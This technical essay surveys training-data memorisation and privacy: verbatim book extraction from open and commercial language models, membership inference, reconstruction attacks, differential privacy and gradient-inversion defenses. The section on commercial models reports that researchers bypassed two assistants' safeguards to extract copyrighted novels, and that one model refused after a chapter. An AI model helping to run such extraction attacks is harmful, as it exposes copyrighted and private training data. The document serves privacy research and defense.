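Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised the most, coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books. Its extraction rate averaged about 0.6% over random passages from Books3, but 0.6% of 200,000 books is as much text as 1,200 whole books. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model of this size could hold about 31 gigabytes, over 100,000 times the length of *The Great Gatsby*, so storing a few novels takes little of its capacity.

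Models probably memorise more of popular books because the web contains many copies and quotations of them, so their text is repeated more often in the training data. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain widely quoted lines. The high figures for famous novels are therefore a poor guide to how much a model memorises of a private email that occurs once in its training data. Popularity is only part of the explanation, because the amount memorised also differed greatly between models that had very probably all trained on the same book. Newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones of similar size.

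Coverage is also a poor guide to what a user could obtain in practice. Someone using this method would need about half of the book for the prefixes and up to 1,000 attempts for some of the suffixes. Cooper and colleagues also tried to generate *Harry Potter* in one go. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had the software search for the most probable continuation, feeding the model's own output back to it. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers intervened only to insert the next chapter heading whenever the output stopped at the end of a chapter. They call the case extreme and unrepresentative of most of the books they tested.

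### Commercial models

Cooper and colleagues tested models that only continue text. Commercial assistants are further trained to follow instructions and decline some requests, and their developers may filter the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether books could still be extracted from four of these assistants in August and September 2025. They tried 13 books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, and supplied only a short passage from the beginning of each.

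The researchers could not see the models' probabilities, so they compared the output with the real book. They counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest stretch, in words | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
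| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced over 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Of the four whole books that came out nearly verbatim, *Harry Potter* and *1984* are still under copyright in the United States. Most other attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Grok 3 produced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but the book is so long that this was about 3,700 words.

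The figures don't rank the models by how much they have memorised, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mostly reported the single run that recovered the most. Gemini and Grok continued the books on request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. GPT-4.1 then refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. The researchers recovered more text when they started again from later chapters, so the 4% partly reflects refusals. Newer models have since superseded all four, and the results may not hold for the newer ones.

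### Can a model be coaxed into text it has not stored?

A user can prompt a language model to output almost anything, so output that matches a training text does not by itself prove that the text was in the weights. The user might paste in a paragraph and ask the model to repeat it, or describe the passage so closely that the model has little left to fill in.

One reply is to count how much information the user supplied. "Mr. and Mrs. D" is six tokens, and with a vocabulary of 128,000, six tokens can carry about 100 bits. Trying many prompts and keeping the best result adds little, since picking one output from 10,000 contributes at most 13 bits. A 304-page novel contains far more information than that. Cooper and colleagues ran the model on their own hardware, so the rest of the text could only have come from the weights.

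The objection is harder to dismiss for the 50-token test, where the prefix is as long as the suffix and a good model can infer a lot from context. Longer prefixes also revealed much more. Coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with a 50-token prefix to nearly 80% with an 800-token one. Perhaps a long enough prefix would make any text extractable.

Cooper and colleagues tested this by running Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no suffix reached the 0.1% threshold, however long the prefix. For one of the books, a novel, the most probable of about 62,000 suffixes had a probability of around one in ten quadrillion. That is 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold, so the threshold is very cautious.

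They also tested Phi 4, a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It reproduced only four short pieces of the book, all famous quotations that were very likely in its training data from other sources. They included passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar check with a novel published in July 2025, and none of the four commercial models could continue even its opening.

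These controls answer the objection for long, distinctive passages, but not for short or predictable ones such as the value of 2¹⁰⁰, which a model may have memorised or calculated. A failed extraction also doesn't prove that a model has stored nothing, so the scores in both studies are lower bounds on what the models have memorised. For example, GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* because its continuation contained no qualifying stretch of the original wording, even though it kept the characters and the plot.

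### Why extraction and membership inference can disagree

Ahmed and colleagues point out that extracting a passage also establishes its membership in the training data, because a model can't memorise text it wasn't trained on. But Hayes and colleagues found that the training passages their membership attack detected most confidently were almost impossible to extract.

Extraction depends on how probable a passage is under the trained model, while membership inference depends on how much training on the passage changed that probability. Suppose a model gives each token of an obscure 50-token passage a probability of 0.33 if the passage was in its training data and 0.30 if it was not. Training on the passage then makes the whole passage 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as probable. With good enough reference models, an attacker could treat that as strong evidence of membership, but even a model trained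 on the passage would have only about a 10⁻²⁴ chance of generating it.

By contrast, a well-known Bible verse is easy to extract if the model gives each token a probability of 0.99. But training on one more book that quotes the verse would barely change those probabilities, so the ratio is close to 1 and a membership attack on that book's copy would fail. Phi 4 reproduced quotations from Coates's book without having trained on the book. Extraction can show that a text was somewhere in the training data, but may not show which document it came from.

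This also explains why membership attacks on pretrained language models can do barely better than guessing on average, as Domingo-Ferrer notes, even though one of those models can reproduce a whole novel. Most of the passages in that average are ordinary, and extraction fails on those too.

### The cost of searching for a record

Domingo-Ferrer's main argument against reconstruction is that testing every possible record is infeasible once a record contains 64 bits of information. He recognizes that people can instead prompt a generative model for personal data or copyrighted text, but considers this another form of guessing.

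A generative model changes the cost of guessing because it proposes the candidates itself, and proposes memorised ones far more often than others. For someone without the model, 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 amount to about 850 bits. For someone who has the model and the right prefix, the number of bits left to guess is

−log₂ p

With p = 0.6, this is 0.7 bits, so the attacker needs fewer than two attempts on average. At the 0.1% threshold, it is 10 bits, or about 1,000 attempts. An attacker therefore does not need to make the search that Domingo-Ferrer rightly calls infeasible. In the commercial tests, generating over three quarters of *Harry Potter* with Gemini cost less than $3.

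His argument still holds for text the model has barely memorised. The obscure report with a probability of 10⁻²⁴ leaves the attacker about 80 bits to guess, which is too many to guess in practice, even though a membership attack might detect that the report was in the training data. The attacker also needs a suitable prefix, which is easy to find for a famous novel but may not be for a private record.

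Domingo-Ferrer also argues that an attacker who lacks the original cannot objectively tell whether a reconstruction is genuine. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this problem for passages near their threshold, where one output in 1,000 is right and nothing distinguishes it from the others. The problem is smaller for strongly memorised text. If six out of ten outputs are identical for 50 tokens, the attacker has good reason to think the passage is memorised, because a model composing freely rarely produces the same wording so often. A telephone number is harder to judge because it is short and an invented one looks just as plausible.

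### Do the weights contain a copy?

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers on whether a model can be an infringing copy of works it was trained on. The High Court in London ruled on Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images. As Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of gen AI* explains, the court held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it was not a copy at all, even if Stability AI had used copies of Getty's works to develop it. The Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it found that both the lyrics a model outputs and the memorised lyrics in its weights can be infringing copies. The facts differed as well as the law, since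 simple prompts had been enough to get the lyrics out of OpenAI's models. Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that no single answer will fit every model and every work. The Munich judgment was under appeal in January 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported later that year that Getty was about to argue its case in the Court of Appeal. The Munich court ruled the same way again in July 2026, against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores a recording without keeping every detail.

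## What can be proved about how much leaks?

A proof can cover every possible attack, while an experiment shows only what one attack recovers from one model, and a better attack may recover more. The first important proofs were about published statistics rather than trained models. In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an attacker can rebuild a data set if someone publishes enough statistics about it with too little noise.

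Suppose a clinic has three patients, Ann, Ben and Carla, and publishes the number of infected patients in several groups. An attacker knows that Ann and Ben are over 60, that Ben and Carla smoke, and that Ann and Carla are women. If the counts for these groups are 1, 1 and 2, the infected patients must be Ann and Carla. If each count may be off by one, six of the eight possible sets of infected patients fit the published counts.

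With enough counts, an attacker can overcome the noise. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) explain Dinur and Nissim's two results in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*. In the first, the attacker gets a count for every possible group of the n people in the data. If no count is off by more than αn, any set of secrets that fits every count to within αn is wrong about at most 4αn people. Suppose the secret is whether each of 100 people is infected, and no count is off by more than five. A guess that is wrong about 21 people must make the same mistake about at least 11 of them, such as calling 11 infected people healthy. The true count in that group is 11 and the guess implies 0, so they cannot both be within five of the published count. The attacker therefore gets at least 80 secrets right, but needs 2¹⁰⁰ counts.

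The second attack runs quickly and needs only about as many randomly chosen counts as there are people, but the counts must be more accurate. The number of secrets it gets wrong is at most a constant times the square of the largest error, so that error must be well below √n, where n is the number of people, for the attack to recover most secrets. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, or 1% of the data set, and for a million people it is 1,000, or 0.1%.

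Larger errors do not guarantee privacy. If the clinic computed its statistics from a random half of its patients, nobody could rebuild the whole data set, but the statistics might expose everyone in that half.

Some of the same researchers used the second method to attack Diffix, a commercial system for answering questions about private data, and inferred which client numbers were in the data (*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, 2018). Cohen and colleagues say that a reconstruction by the US Census Bureau in 2018 motivated the bureau's switch to differential privacy. Domingo-Ferrer objects that many different data sets may fit the same published statistics. That is true in general, but when Dinur and Nissim's conditions hold, all the data sets that fit must agree about nearly everyone.

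### How far parameters resemble statistics

The parameters of a simple model are statistics in almost the same sense. Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012), in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, start from the fact that the gradients add up to zero once training has converged. Suppose the clinic fits f(x) = wx + b to predict infection (s = 1 for infected patients, 0 for others) from the number of earlier admissions, x. At the best w and b,

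sum of s = sum of f(x)

sum of s × x = sum of f(x) × x

An attacker who has the model and knows everyone's admissions can compute both right-hand sides. If three patients had one, two and four admissions and the model is f(x) = 0.357x − 0.5, the sums are 1 and 4. The first sum is the number of infected patients and the second is their total admissions, so the only infected patient is the third, who had four admissions.

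Each parameter gives one such equation, so two parameters reveal very little about 1,000 patients. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues' theorem therefore requires the owner to release many models, one for every combination of a fixed number of the known fields. It also requires at least about as many fields as people, and noise well below 1/√n in each coefficient. The theorem applies to both linear and logistic regression.

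An attacker who doesn't know the inputs also faces the problem that different data sets can give the same parameters, including in ReLU networks. In an example from *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025), the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same fitted line as (1, 1) and (2, 2).

More recently, Levi and Dagan (2026) proved in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* that any learning method accurate on every distribution must, on some distribution, let an attacker recover a constant fraction of the training examples. The proof turns membership inference into reconstruction by testing every record on a list of candidates. For 1,000 training examples and a 1% risk of error, the list might have 100 million candidates, so the test's false positive rate could be no higher than about one in ten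 billion. When there are too many possible records to list, the attacker designs the data so that the records fall into a manageable number of categories, then tests one candidate from each.

The proof rules out a method that is both accurate and resistant to reconstruction on every distribution. It doesn't show that hospital records or photographs are as exposed, because the attacker in the proof designs the distribution and knows its parameters. The main result also concerns a simple task, estimating an average from data with far more fields than examples.

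### The limit on membership inference

Differential privacy limits leaks from the other side. Let S be the set of all models that would lead an attacker to answer "member". If the record was in the training set, the probability that training produces a model in S is the attack's true positive rate. If the record was not, that probability is the false positive rate. The definition of differential privacy relates the two:

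true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues use this form of the bound in *That which we call private* (2019). It holds for every record. It also holds however the attacker chooses S, so it covers both black-box and white-box attacks.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, ε = 1 limits the true positive rate to 2.72 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. At ε = 8, the same calculation gives 298%, so it sets no limit. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit, but it still allows a true positive rate of 99.97%. The table ignores δ. Its last column uses the formula 1/(1 + e^−ε), from *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024), for an attacker who starts with even odds.

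| ε | Largest share of members found at a 0.1% false positive rate | Highest possible accuracy with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

A typical δ of 0.00001 adds only 0.001 percentage points to the true positive rate, but it also permits a procedure that publishes a training record once in 100,000 runs. An attacker who claimed that a record was in the training data only when it was published this way would always be right. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) therefore finds that a positive δ can leave no limit on the precision of such rare claims.

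These bounds describe the worst case, and real attacks may fall well short of them. Erlingsson and colleagues tested the simple loss-threshold attack on a model trained on shopping records. With ε = 1, the attack found 5.6% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, while the bound allows 13.6%. With ε = 10, the attack found 7.8%, while the bound allows nearly all members to be found. A stronger attack would have narrowed the gap, but the bound also has to hold against an attacker who knows every other training record.

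The value of ε depends on the method of analysis as well as on the model. For the same amount of noise, Erlingsson and colleagues got an ε of 125 from the simplest analysis, 12.3 from a better one and 1 from the best, although the model was equally private in all three cases. A large ε may therefore mean that the model leaks a lot, or only that the proof is loose.

### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent. Each step works as follows:

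1. Include each training example in the batch with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example, and shorten any gradient longer than C to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry.
4. Update the parameters with the result.

In the clinic model, the patient with three admissions had the gradient (−6, −2), whose length is 6.3. Clipping it to length 1 gives (−0.95, −0.32). Clipping changes only the length, so dividing the first entry by the second still gives three admissions, and clipping alone would not stop the attack. Suppose σ = 2 and the noise is (1.3, −0.8). Adding it to the clipped gradient gives (0.35, −1.12), and the ratio becomes −0.3, from which an attacker learns nothing useful about the patient.

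Clipping is necessary because it limits the noise needed to hide any one patient. Without it, a very unusual patient could have a gradient of length 1,000, which noise of size 2 would not hide. The same noise hardly affects what many patients have in common, so properties of the whole data set stay visible, as they did with private k-means.

The clipping and noise in DP-SGD act directly on the cause of the leak. Clipping limits how far the clinic's one patient with the rare disease can move the weight v in each step, and the noise moves v whether or not that patient is in the data. The model then can't learn this patient's stay accurately. Feldman's theory predicts this loss of accuracy on rare cases.

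Repeated steps weaken the protection. Over T steps the patient's contributions can add up in proportion to T, while the random noise grows only as √T. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give the rough formula

ε ≈ q × √(T × log(1/δ)) / σ

With q = 0.01, T = 1,000, δ = 0.00001 and σ = 1, this is about 1.1. Four times as many steps would double it. The guarantee covers every noisy gradient as well as the final model. But in federated learning, it protects clients from the server only if they add the noise before the server can read their updates.

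### Why reconstruction is harder than membership inference

In many data sets, membership is no secret. Everyone knows that a phone owner is on the network, but not where the phone has been. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, therefore asked how accurately an attacker could estimate a value in a training record. For a single value that lies in a range of width R, they proved that

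mean squared error ≥ R² / (4(e^ε − 1))

If an attacker tries to estimate an age between 0 and 100 when ε = 2, the mean squared error is at least 391, so the estimate is typically off by almost 20 years. At the same ε, an attacker might correctly guess whether a record was in the training data 88% of the time.

This simple form of the bound applies only to unbiased attackers, whose estimates are right on average whatever the true value is. At ε = 0.1 it gives a typical error of 154 years, but always guessing 50 is never off by more than 50 years. Real attackers use background knowledge such as the plausible range of ages, so the simple bound can overstate the protection.

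Hayes and colleagues instead start from the attacker's chance of guessing the record without the model. With δ = 0,

chance of reconstruction ≤ e^ε × chance of guessing beforehand

Suppose a training photograph shows a car, and the attacker wants the four digits on its license plate. There are 10,000 possibilities, so at ε = 4 the attacker's chance of recovering the right one is at most 0.55%. A membership attack at the same ε could be right 98% of the time. An attacker guessing membership often starts with a 50% chance of being right, but one guessing the four digits faces about 13 bits of uncertainty, most of which remains after a limited leak.

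The protection shrinks if the attacker can already narrow the target record to a few candidates. Hayes and colleagues tested an attacker who had a list of ten candidates, all the other training records and all the noisy gradients. The attacker subtracts the known records' gradients from each noisy gradient, compares what remains with the gradient each candidate would have produced, and picks the candidate that matches best overall. For DP-SGD with ε = 4, a more precise bound limited the success rate to about 20% when each batch held 1% of the data, and 35% when it held almost all of it. The attack succeeded about 15% and 32% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The bound therefore can't be lowered much, and ε alone does not determine the risk of reconstruction.

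An attacker without such a list needs far weaker privacy settings to succeed. When Hayes and colleagues ran a version of gradient inversion on all the noisy gradients, it began to work only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. A better search might succeed at a smaller ε, so staying below these values does not guarantee protection.

Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, proved a bound that covers biased attackers too. They first limit how many bits training can reveal about one record, then work out how much error must remain. In the simplest case, a record has m independent fields that follow bell curves of equal width, and training reveals at most γ bits. Then

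attacker's error / error of the best guess without the model ≥ 2^(−γ/m)

where the errors are root mean squared errors. If a record has ten fields and training reveals ten bits, the attacker can at best halve the error. For real images, Bourne and Allison estimate the uncertainty from a sample. Their bounds still guaranteed some error at ε above 10 on digits, faces and two collections of everyday photographs. But the guarantee is an average over the population, so an attacker might reconstruct an unusual record more accurately.

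### Noise and pruning without a proof

Developers can also add noise to gradients without calculating what privacy it guarantees. Zhu and colleagues tried this in the 2019 paper that introduced gradient matching. With noise at a scale of 0.001, the recovered images were still recognizable. Raising the scale to 0.01 stopped the attack but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.3% to 45.3%, or to 46.2% with a different type of noise. Storing gradients at half the usual precision barely reduced accuracy but did not stop the attack.

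Pruning, which sets the smallest entries of a gradient to zero, looked like a much better defense. The recovered images became unrecognizable once more than about 20% of the entries were set to zero. Earlier work on compressing gradients had removed over 99% of the entries without losing accuracy, so Zhu and colleagues recommended compression as a practical defense.

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) shows how far that conclusion depended on the attack. Ren and Zhang pruned 90% of each gradient and scored how similar the reconstructions were to the originals, where 1 means identical. CI-Net is a newer attack that uses an image generator.

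| Images | Original 2019 attack, pruned | CI-Net, no defense | CI-Net, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.11 |

On CIFAR-10, pruning stopped the old attack but barely hindered the new one. The remaining 10% of the entries evidently held enough information for the new attack, but the old one could not use it. Pruning did help on the other two datasets. The networks used sigmoids, which make gradient inversion easier, so the scores may be lower for ordinary networks.

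Ren and Zhang also propose a defense, NODE, which adds noise at right angles to the gradient. The noise is scaled so that the shared gradient always has a fixed cosine similarity to the true one. With a similarity of 0.2, CI-Net's score on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.24, while the model's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. They also state a theorem that NODE has the same differential privacy guarantee as DP-SGD, provided no example's gradient is too long compared with the average.

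That theorem can't be right, because the fixed angle gives an attacker an exact test. An attacker who knows the rest of the batch can compute the batch's gradient with and without a suspected member, and check which version has a similarity of exactly 0.2 to the shared gradient. The wrong version would pass only by coincidence. The experiments suggest that NODE makes images hard to reconstruct, but it does not hide membership from such an attacker.

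### The cost in accuracy, and whether regularisation is enough

Domingo-Ferrer argues that differential privacy with meaningful settings can reduce accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and that this may be unnecessary. The loss depends heavily on ε. In 2023, Hayes and colleagues trained the last layer of a network already trained on public photographs. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.9% without privacy, 91.3% at ε = 100, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 61.9% at ε = 1. Protection against reconstruction may therefore reduce accuracy by a few points, while a strong guarantee against membership inference, at ε = 1, reduced it by 32 points in this test.

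Ren and Zhang (2026) measured the effects of noise more recently, although the noise level alone does not determine ε. Noise strong enough to reduce CI-Net's score on CIFAR-10 from 0.99 to 0.29 also lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 85.1%, and the same noise lowered accuracy on chest X-rays from 91.2% to 85.0%.

The alternative is regularisation, which covers ordinary measures against overfitting such as dropout and weight decay. Domingo-Ferrer notes that regularisation failed to prevent memorisation in the 2019 experiments with planted secrets, but that a later study found it could balance privacy, accuracy and computation better than differential privacy.

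The two studies measured different things. Most importantly, the earlier one tested random sequences, which are extreme outliers, while the later one ran a standard membership attack on ordinary records. They also measured the models' usefulness differently, one by accuracy and the other by loss on new data. Finally, the later study tried many combinations of regularisation and kept the best, while the earlier one did not look for the best settings.

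Jebreel and colleagues' experiments with LiRA make a good case for regularisation where ordinary records are concerned. But LiRA still found 2.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is ten times the most that ε = 1 would allow. If δ is negligible, a training procedure with a true positive rate 27 times its false positive rate must have an ε of at least log 27, or about 3.3. A stronger attack could only raise this lower bound, and regularisation doesn't guarantee an upper one.

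The planted sequences are unlike most training records, but so are some real records that need protection. Telephone and identity numbers are also close to random, and a patient with a rare disease is an outlier. The average leakage over ordinary records would hardly change if the model had memorised that one patient's record completely.
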